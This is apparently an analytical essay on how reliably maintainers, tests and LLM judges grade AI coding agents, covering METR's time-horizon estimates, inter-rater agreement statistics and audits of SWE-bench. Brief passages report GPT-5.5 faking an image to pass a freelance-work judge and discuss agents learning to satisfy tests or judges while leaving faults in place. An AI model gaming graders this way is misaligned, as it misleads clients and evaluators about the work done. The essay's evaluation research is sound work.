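| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6-fold |

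A typical reduction is about sixfold. The reductions in the table are calculated from rounded horizons, and the rounding matters most when a horizon is only two minutes. GPT-5's reduction could be anywhere between 16-fold and 26-fold.

These horizons in minutes can't be compared directly with those on METR's main chart, where GPT-5 has a horizon of more than three hours, because SWE-bench's human times assume someone who already knows the code. The reduction in horizon when maintainers grade the code instead of tests might apply to other tasks, but only where tests and maintainers disagree as often as they do here.

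The reliability of the maintainers' column depends on the extrapolation behind it. SWE-bench gives human times only as ranges. METR represents each range by its geometric mean, so all tasks estimated to take between 15 minutes and an hour count as 30-minute tasks. When graded by tests, most models succeed on about half to two thirds of attempts, so the 50% point falls within the range of task lengths in the benchmark.

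Maintainers, in contrast, accepted well under half of every model's attempts. METR therefore has to extend the fitted curve to shorter tasks to find the length at which they would accept 50%, and the result depends heavily on the curve's slope. If maintainers accept a quarter of an agent's attempts at 30-minute tasks, its horizon is 8 minutes with a slope of 0.86, but 3 minutes with a slope of 0.5 and 12 minutes with a slope of 1.2. The benchmark groups tasks into a few broad ranges of length, which are too coarse to determine the slope.

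The maintainers' verdicts are also noisy. METR adjusts its headline merge rates to account for maintainers accepting only 68% of golden patches, but it does not say in the appendix that it made the same adjustment to the merge decisions behind the horizons. If it used unadjusted decisions, the maintainers' horizons are too short, because some of the rejected patches would have been accepted by another reviewer or on another day.

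If maintainers accepted a constant share of the code that passes tests, then at the adjusted share of 0.57, an agent with a slope of 0.86 would have a horizon a tenth as long as its tests-only horizon. At the unadjusted share of 0.37, it would have no 50% horizon. METR nevertheless reports a horizon for every model. For four of the five, it is about a tenth or more of the tests-only horizon, and for GPT-5 it is about a twentieth. The evidence supports a large reduction, probably several-fold for these models on these tasks, but not a specific multiplier.

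### Whether the gap is growing

METR also compared how fast maintainers' verdicts and test results improved. By its headline measure, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. That standard error is too small, because it doesn't account for the choice of models or the uncertainty in the 68% baseline.

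The result also changes with the sample:

| Sample | Extra growth in the test pass rate, points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were state of the art at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Leaving out GPT-5, the one model that wasn't state of the art on this benchmark, removes more than half of the difference. In scikit-learn, the only project with two reviewers, the gap shrank over time, though the estimate is too noisy to rule out that it grew.

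A more basic problem with measuring the trend in percentage points is that the gap can widen even if maintainers accept the same share of passing patches from every model. If that share is 57%, a 10-point rise in the test pass rate raises the merge rate by only 5.7 points. In METR's sample, the test pass rate rose by about 28 points a year, so a constant 57% share would have widened the gap by about 12 points a year, slightly more than the 9.6 that METR measured. In the unadjusted figures, the expected widening is about 18 points a year and the measured widening is 15.5. The widening gap is therefore not evidence that maintainers accept a smaller share of newer models' passing patches.

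The recomputed horizons, however, seem to grow at different rates. In a straight-line fit to METR's point estimates, the tests-only horizon doubles about every 4 months and the maintainers' horizon about every 14. But much of this difference comes from GPT-5's two-minute horizon. Without that model, the maintainers' horizon doubles about every 8 months. METR's interval for the difference in doubling time, from −158 to 2 months, includes everything from a maintainers' horizon that hardly grows to one that grows slightly faster than the tests-only horizon.

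The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that merge rates hadn't improved at all since early 2025. Its author compared three descriptions of METR's five merge rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. He or she left out one model at a time, fit each description to the other four, and predicted the missing rate. The constant had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.0100, followed by the step at 0.0117 and the line at 0.0129.

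These errors are almost the same size. Their square roots are 10, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, so the constant beat the line by less than 1.5 points in a typical prediction. The line is also at a disadvantage when the left-out model is the oldest or the newest, because it has to extrapolate from four noisy points, while the constant just predicts their average. With only five models, a constant could easily predict better than a line even if merge rates were rising.

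The post is right that METR's merge rates don't demonstrate steady improvement during 2025, but this doesn't establish its conclusion that models stopped getting better at programming. On the same 95 issues, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problems with rejected patches also shifted from serious failures to style, but a merge rate counts both as rejections. The choice of models may also hide progress, because three of the five belong to Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line and GPT-5 was unusually weak on the quality that maintainers care about.

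### Evidence on newer models

All of METR's double-graded data predates the models that most programmers used in 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the March design with newer models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed the faults that would make them refuse to merge the code. An attempt with any of these faults scores zero, and other attempts earn points for meeting further quality criteria.

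One task was to add a helper function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for only the first line of long warnings and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if someone later makes the helper write to a file, the remaining lines will still go to the error output. The maintainer had listed this as a reason to refuse the merge.

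In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. We can't turn these scores into an acceptance share, because Lu and colleagues don't report how often the same attempts would have passed on tests alone. Programs and language models apply the criteria that the maintainers wrote, and the maintainers didn't read the attempts themselves.

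By October, newer models did considerably better even on harder material. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has tasks with 43% more grounds for refusal, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The stronger models lost far less in the move from the old version to the new one:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
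| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

If capable models lose less under a stricter criterion, the acceptance share should rise as models improve, and the stricter horizon should grow faster than the tests-only one. METR's headline trend suggests the opposite. But Cognition made the tasks bigger when it raised the standard, so the weaker models may have done worse because of the tasks' size. Both versions of Cognition's benchmark also start from a merge standard, whereas METR compared a merge standard with tests.

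The newsletter Latent Space (2026) reports that scores on FrontierCode's easiest tier accelerated sharply towards December 2025. If so, METR's sample, which ends in September 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, just misses the change. Many programmers say they noticed a similar jump around then, but no one has yet checked this impression by measuring merge rates for the models released then.

Merge rates on GitHub can overstate how often maintainers would accept an agent's unaided work, because the developer who submits a pull request has usually chosen the task and may have corrected the code or discarded earlier attempts. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and found that 71% were merged, roughly twice the raw acceptance share in METR's study.

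The developer who submits a pull request often also decides whether to merge it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined what happened when a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. The 297 developers who had used it mostly switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Their pull requests were only 1.4 percentage points more likely to be merged within a week when Fable 5 was available, and the interval, from −1.4 to 4.3, includes zero.

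This is only weak evidence that better test scores don't produce more mergeable code. More than nine in ten pull requests were merged within a week whichever model people used, so a better model had almost no room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that the developer who opened the pull request had also merged it in 95% of cases, and that nobody else had approved it in 90%. An independent maintainer might have refused much of the code that these developers let into their own projects.

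A merge doesn't guarantee that the code does what its author promised. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-tested 30 merged fixes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eight made the program slower at one of three workload sizes, and 14 changed its behaviour in a way that the description didn't mention. Maintainers' review is stricter than the tests, but it also passes some code that should fail.

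### One attempt and no feedback

The main objection to METR's comparison is that it holds agents to a standard that human programmers don't meet either. Each agent had a single attempt, couldn't ask what the project preferred, and got no review comments. Human contributors routinely revise their work after review, and many of the golden patches presumably went through this process before the projects merged them. A fair comparison would use first drafts from both agents and humans, or let both revise.

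METR concedes nearly all of this. It says it isn't claiming a limit on what agents can do, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. It also warns against treating the merge rates as a comparison of AI and humans under equal conditions. In the pilot, METR spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions and used an agent program without specialised tools. It suggested that a few good examples from each project might have helped.

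Even one round of feedback could change the horizon a great deal. The agent with a slope of 0.86 and an acceptance share of 0.57 has a stricter horizon that is a tenth of its tests-only horizon. If it could repair half of its rejected patches after reading the maintainer's comments, its acceptance share would rise to about 0.79, and its stricter horizon to about half of the tests-only one. The repair rate is invented, but the pilot gives some reason for optimism. METR thought a person could fix the passing submissions in about 15 to 30 minutes, and much of that work was the kind an agent could do if someone pointed it out.

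Better instructions alone may achieve less. The agent in METR's pilot was told to run any style checks the project provided, but three of the four passing submissions still had formatting, style-check or type errors. FrontierCode's prompts include each project's guidelines on tests and style, yet Opus 4.8 scored only 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks. These tasks are deliberately difficult, so the score doesn't show how much the guidelines helped, only that they weren't enough for a high score. Style guidelines also won't fix a patch that doesn't solve the problem.

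Whether feedback should count depends on what the horizon is used for. Someone who wants to know how much an agent can do unsupervised has good reason to judge the first submission, since every round of comments takes a maintainer's time. For a company whose engineers review all code anyway, success after one or two rounds of review is a more realistic measure. The company would then need to account for the reviewers' time, and the human task times should include people's revisions after review. METR suggests a similar study comparing how long agents and humans take to reach a finished patch.

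A productivity trial captures some of this back-and-forth, because developers correct the agent as they work. METR's first trial found that AI tools from early 2025 made tasks take about 20% longer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed many of the people who benefit most from it. Some of the others ran several agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took. METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how AI tools currently affect the time tasks take.

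The gap could also close if developers train agents to satisfy reviewers. Many recent gains came from training models on tasks that a program can check, which rewards code that passes tests whether or not anyone would want to maintain it. In the pilot, METR suggested that language models might act as judges and provide the missing reward for documentation and style. The acceptance share could rise quickly if these models judge well, but if they miss some problems, agents will learn to write code that scores well with those problems still in it.

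Maintainers may change their standards too. Conventions about naming, layout and reuse exist largely so that other people can understand the code later. METR notes that some of these conventions may matter less once agents do most of the reading and editing, but thinks this somewhat unlikely because a tidy codebase seems useful to anyone who has to extend it. Projects that receive far more agent-written code than they can review may instead become stricter. A time horizon based on merge decisions could therefore rise or fall even if the agents stayed the same.

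## How far human graders agree, and how to correct for their noise

A horizon based on merge decisions also depends on how consistently maintainers decide. In METR's March 2026 study, maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 golden patches (68%), even though the projects had already merged all of them.

On average, the maintainers rated the golden patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they put about 40 of the 47 at 80% or more. They therefore considered at least eight of the 15 patches they rejected nearly finished. Much of their disagreement with the original decision is about whether an almost finished change is good enough to merge.

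The maintainers may have rejected merged code for reasons other than inconsistency. The issues were old, and a project's conventions can change in the years after a merge. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, which may have made them more cautious. But METR concedes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the merged code, which would have raised the acceptance rate.

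Only one maintainer reviewed each golden patch, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. If every patch had a 68% chance of acceptance at each review, two maintainers would agree on only about 56% of them (0.68² + 0.32²). If today's maintainers apply a stricter standard than the people who merged the code, two of them could agree on every patch.

The sample is also small, so a 95% interval for the golden rate runs from about 54% to 80%.

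### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high for a trivial reason: two graders who reject almost everything will agree almost always, even if they never look at the work. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement we'd expect if both graders kept their usual acceptance rates but decided independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

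Suppose two reviewers each accept 60% of patches and agree on 70%. By chance they would both accept 36% and both reject 16%, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 52%. Kappa is then 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38.

In *DiagEval* (2026), two annotators independently judged whether generated software projects met their requirements, and they agreed on 611 of 662 cases (92.3%). Each passed about 82% of the projects, so they would agree 71% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.73. The first annotator was stricter in 24 of the 51 disputed cases and the second in the other 27. Because these disagreements nearly cancel out, either annotator's judgments would produce almost the same benchmark score.

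### Correcting the merge rate

METR divides each model's merge rate by the golden rate of 68%, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. This correction is right if maintainers reject 32% of good work and never accept bad work.

Rogan and Gladen published the general version in 1978, for screening tests that make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a share θ of the patches really deserves acceptance. Reviewers accept good patches with probability s and bad ones with probability f. The acceptance rate they produce is

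r = θs + (1 − θ)f

and solving for θ gives

θ = (r − f)/(s − f)

When f is zero, this formula reduces to METR's division. If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, the corrected rate is (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%. METR's correction therefore overstates the agents' success rate if maintainers accept any bad patches, which they presumably do. For instance, re-tests showed that several merged performance fixes had made the program slower.

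On one issue out of 27 in METR's data, maintainers accepted code that had failed the tests. METR attributes this to an error in the tests. If the maintainer was wrong instead, f is about 4%, though with so few issues it could be as high as 19%. Bad patches that pass the tests are probably harder to spot, so f may be higher for them.

The table shows how these assumptions change METR's example and the average gap between test scores and maintainers' scores. In the gap column, f applies only to patches that passed the tests.

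| Good work accepted (s) | Bad work accepted (f) | A 34% merge rate becomes | Average gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | no correction | 34% | 34.9 |
| 68% | 0% | 50% | 24.2 |
| 68% | 4% | 47% | about 26 |
| 68% | 10% | 41% | about 28 |
| 54% | 0% | 63% | about 16 |
| 80% | 0% | 43% | about 29 |

The correction matters a good deal, but no plausible version closes the gap.

All of these corrections assume that maintainers make the same errors on agents' code as on human code, which may be wrong if they can tell which is which. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willingly they would accept changes that had passed a project's automatic checks. For all eight types of change, they were less willing to accept changes written by an AI. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated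 it higher. METR acknowledges that its maintainers could have guessed from the style which patches came from agents. If they did, and marked those patches down, dividing by 68% corrects too little.

Grader noise distorts a time horizon more than a merge rate. If an agent were exactly as good as the human authors, and maintainers accepted 68% of its work at every task length, its uncorrected 50% horizon would be unlimited, but it would have no 80% horizon. METR's correction would raise its score to 100% at every task length, making both horizons unlimited.

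For weaker agents, grader noise has the same effect as an acceptance share of 0.68. An agent with a slope of 0.86 and a true horizon of 60 minutes would appear to have a horizon of 18 minutes, even if every patch that passed the tests deserved to be merged. Noise alone could therefore produce a threefold drop. If METR's recomputed horizons used decisions that weren't corrected for noise, this could explain a large part of their roughly sixfold reduction.

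Adding more reviewers per patch would reduce the noise slowly. If reviewers' errors were independent, a majority of three would accept 76% of the golden patches and a majority of five would accept 81%. METR would therefore need about five reviews of every patch before a perfect agent could have an 80% horizon without a correction for reviewer noise.

### How often experts agree about professional work

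In other studies, several people judged the same work, so their agreement can be measured directly. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote or a legal document. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers completed for pay, such as animations and floor plans. The table compares these studies with the software projects described above. Its last three kappas are estimates from the published percentages.

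| What the graders decided | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether generated software meets its requirements | 92.3% | 0.73 |
| Which of two pieces of professional work is better | 70.8% | at most 0.42 |
| Which of two AI versions of a freelance project is better | 56.9% | about 0.35 |
| Whether a client would accept a freelance project | 94.4% | 0.04 to 0.41 |

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rank unlabelled human and AI responses to a request from their own occupation. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. A win for the AI scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the agreement between two experts was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so an expert who called a tie half agreed with one who picked a winner. Graders who guessed would reach at least 50% agreement on this measure, so kappa can't be higher than about 0.42.

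Ignoring ties, we'd see 70.8% agreement if each expert gave the wrong verdict about 18% of the time, independently and equally often in both directions. A model whose work was really better in 20% of cases would then appear to win 31%, and one whose work was better in 80% would appear to win 69%. This distortion makes weak models look better and strong ones worse, and averaging over thousands of comparisons doesn't remove it.

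Two experts can also agree because they both like how a slide deck looks, whether or not its figures are right. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that little is known about how the graders were led to think like a paying customer rather than judge superficial features. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The experts may also not have been fully blind, since Grok's responses occasionally named Grok.

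*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, using the freelancer's version as a reference, and took the majority verdict. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance, because even the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. With 94.4% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be close to zero if each evaluator accepted 3% of the work, but about 0.41, or moderate, if each accepted 5%.

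The evaluators also compared pairs of AI versions, which is harder because neither is obviously professional. They could prefer either version or call the two equal, and they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time. They preferred opposite versions only 5.9% of the time. Most disagreements were therefore about whether a difference was large enough to count, much like the maintainers' disagreements about nearly finished patches.

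Low scores are very sensitive to wrongful rejections. Two of the researchers re-graded 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections, which puts the rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But if 5.8% of projects were wrongly rejected, a measured success rate of 2.5% would mean a true rate of about 8%. The team audited every acceptance but only a sample of the rejections, so its checks were better at catching errors that raised scores than errors that lowered them.

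SWE-bench Verified also relies on human judgments, but of the tasks rather than the agents' work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that might reject correct solutions. Three developers rated each task's problems from 0 to 3, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating, so one developer's serious objection was enough to remove a task. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks.

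We can't tell from that percentage how far the developers agreed. Each of them objected to about 68% of the tasks if they always agreed, but only about 32% if their objections were independent. OpenAI chose this rule because it preferred losing some good tasks to keeping bad ones. Under the same rule, three maintainers with independent errors would accept only 31% of METR's golden patches.

### Language models as judges

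Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as graders. The early results for code were poor. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared GPT-4's judgments with test results and found a kappa of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. GPT-4 tended to approve code with bugs or missing features.

Newer models are still less consistent than people on several questions of quality. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested how Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rated code summaries, messages describing code changes, and code readability. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but handles several graders and numerical scales. It compared the models' ratings with the human median and, to make the comparison fair, each person's ratings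 with the median of the other people's.

| Question | Human | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the message describe the change? | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.54 |
| How well does it explain the reason for the change? | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| How readable is the code? | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.19 |

The models ran on prompts written for older judges, which may have hurt their performance. Two systems that combine several verdicts from a smaller model did about as well as people on readability, but not consistently on the other tasks. The nine human raters also agreed least on readability, with an alpha of 0.23. This low agreement is a problem for merge decisions, because maintainers care about readability and tests miss it.

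He and colleagues also explain why some judges seem superhuman. On the summaries that people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's content ratings matched the human median with an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45, while the human raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. But a human rater put in the judge's place had a similar lead. He and colleagues had classed a summary as contested because the remaining raters disagreed about it, so anyone outside that group was bound to look better.

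A judge's error rates can also change with the work it grades. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compares its judge with 292 human verdicts. Every solution the judge accepted in that comparison was correct, but it rejected 35% of all correct solutions. The paper therefore treats its measured success rate of about 55% as a lower bound, and a correction like METR's would raise it to about 85%. Yet the same judge accepted four of five solutions that weren't valid Java and so wouldn't compile.

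The clearest warning comes from the Remote Labor Index. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described an automated judge that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would. Its developers set its threshold so that it accepted about as much work from four older models as people had. They then tried it on two newer ones:

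| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted at most about 3% of the older models' bad work, even if every acceptance was a mistake, but at least 11% of the newer models' bad work. Better models produce failures that are harder to detect. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but a trend based on its verdicts would have been far too steep. The Rogan–Gladen correction wouldn't have fixed this if it had used error rates measured on the older models.

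The correction also can't make up for a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when s and f are close, because it divides by their difference. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no faults in a batch of conversations where people had confirmed 23, and the formula can't recover faults from a count of zero.

Correcting for the errors of even a reasonably good LLM judge takes many human-graded examples. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of the answers in a very large test set, getting a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points for the corrected score takes about 200 human-graded examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong.

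For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. That small gap is less reassuring because guessing would give about 50% agreement. The figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader couldn't assess reliably. The grader also agreed with experts less when grading strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own responses.

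### When rubrics raise agreement

A rubric, a list of criteria written before grading starts, can raise agreement by settling questions that graders would otherwise answer differently. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), people disagreed about nine code patches because the patches changed more than the issue required, and about only two because of doubts over correctness. A written rule about extra changes could settle many such cases without anyone having to ignore a fault. The researchers also improved the standard itself by editing rubrics that followed the original patch too closely, so that the judge could accept other correct solutions.

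Graders also agree well when a judgment is split into small questions. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two people checked 852 individual criteria and agreed on 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.75. A single language-model judge agreed with them just as often. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports strong agreement between models and people on narrow checks of an agent's behaviour, such as which files it read. The models struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track all its actions through a long log.

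Answers to the small questions may not add up to an answer to the large one. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each freelance project but dropped them because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They asked for an overall verdict instead. To improve agreement, they trained evaluators to take the client's point of view and to excuse small flaws in the AI's work that the freelancer's version shared. They revised the instructions until agreement on a sample reached at least 85%. This made the standard clearer while still letting evaluators reject work for faults nobody had anticipated.

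Researchers can also raise measured agreement without improving the judge, by accepting larger differences between scores. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), the kappa between GPT-3.5 and a human annotator was 0.38 when their scores could differ by one point and 0.64 when they could differ by three.

Dropping the disputed cases has a similar effect. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) kept only benchmark tasks on which all the original annotators had agreed. Two of its researchers then reviewed the labels, with a kappa of 0.928. Filtering this way is a sensible way to get clean labels, but the figure applies only to tasks that people already found easy to judge. Such tasks can be rare. In He and colleagues' sample, all six raters gave the same score for how well a message described a change in only 8.5% of cases.

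Graders can all agree and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* acknowledges that the benchmark still had faults after three experts had independently reviewed every task.

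## Audits of automated graders and added tests for secure code

Unlike human graders, a test suite usually gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong. It can accept an attempt that doesn't do the job (a false pass), usually because the tests check less than the task requires. It can also reject an attempt that does the job (a false fail), often because the tests check for a detail that isn't in the task description. False passes make the measured time horizon too long, and false fails make it too short.

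### What each error does to a horizon

Suppose the tests accept a share a of bad attempts and reject a share b of good ones. As in the Rogan–Gladen correction, an agent whose true success rate is p then has a measured success rate of

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Substituting METR's curve for p gives the measured horizon at a success rate s, where h is the true 50% horizon:

h((1 − b − s)/(s − a))^(1/β)

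The table applies this formula to an agent with a true 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86.

| Errors in the tests | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 min | 12 min |
| Accept 10% of bad work | 78 min | 14 min |
| Reject 10% of good work | 46 min | 5 min |
| Both of these | 60 min | 6 min |
| Accept 25% of bad work | 134 min | 19 min |
| Reject 20% of good work | 33 min | none |

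If tests reject 10% of good work and accept 10% of bad work, the errors cancel out at the 50% horizon but halve the measured 80% horizon. An agent with an 80% success rate produces four times as much good work as bad, so the tests wrongly reject more work than they wrongly accept.

False passes can also distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% one, but only if they are common on tasks the agent finds easy. The table assumes they aren't, because an agent that is nearly perfect on short tasks produces little bad work there. But the tests might omit a requirement that the agent neglects even on the simplest tasks. A fixed share of its passes would then be false at every task length, and correcting them would have the same effect as having a reviewer reject that share.

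### Correct work that fails

In June 2025, SWE-bench Verified still looked fairly reliable. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, checked 40 of them by hand for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

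OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit that found more faults. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the benchmark's other 362 tasks.

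In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in the mathematics library sympy, but the tests check all three bugs that the original human change fixed.

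If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best model at the time had 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure progress. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of the web framework Django. Tests like these favour models that saw the project's later history in training over models that have to work from the description alone.

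OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labeled "Flawed". The faults in SWE-bench Verified also affect the time horizons METR calculated from it, but not METR's headline figures.

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its report on the audit, covers the 731 public tasks, of which an automated filter flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In another review, with five engineers assigned to each flagged task, the engineers found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low.

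The best score on SWE-bench Pro is nevertheless 80.3%, so the best model must have passed some of the 30% of tasks that are broken. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, but the engineers named this as the most common problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Under either count, the model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or faulty instructions. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered them from training.

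Similar faults are common in other benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 reported major faults, so some of the reports are false alarms. The agent also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had identified independently. The false alarms and missed faults may roughly cancel out in the total.

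When the researchers removed the tasks with reported faults, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The increase suggests that false fails outweigh false passes on the removed tasks. It doesn't show that the remaining scores are accurate, because bad work can still pass on the remaining tasks.

Tests written for grading may reject less good work than tests taken from old pull requests. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent has to repair the code. Two of the researchers examined 50 attempts that had failed only the hidden test. They judged 45 to be real failures, three to be false fails and two to be ambiguous, for an estimated error rate of 6% (interval 2% to 16%). All three false fails came from two tasks. In one of these, the agent had rejected an invalid login token with a different error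 code from the one the test required.

Benchmark designers can also check task descriptions before any agent attempts the tasks. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three models from different companies judged whether each specification gave a competent engineer everything needed to pass the hidden tests. The benchmark includes only the 4,404 specifications that all three accepted. Agents had never solved 575 of these without seeing the tests, so a task can be fair even if no agent has solved it that way. But the reviewing models could see the tests, which may have made some omissions in the specifications harder to notice.

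### Wrong work that passes

OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. This is a good way to find false fails but a poor way to find false passes, because researchers have to find those by re-examining attempts that the grader passed.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. Two of the researchers checked by hand the cases where an agent's patch and the golden patch gave different results. They found gaps in the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong. One task required a curve-fitting function to cope with missing data. The original test removed both coordinates of a point at once, so it passed a patch that crashed when only one was missing. Bugs in the program that read the test results had wrongly passed another 79 patches.

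SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original human change modified. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on patches from three agents and found that 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests failed.

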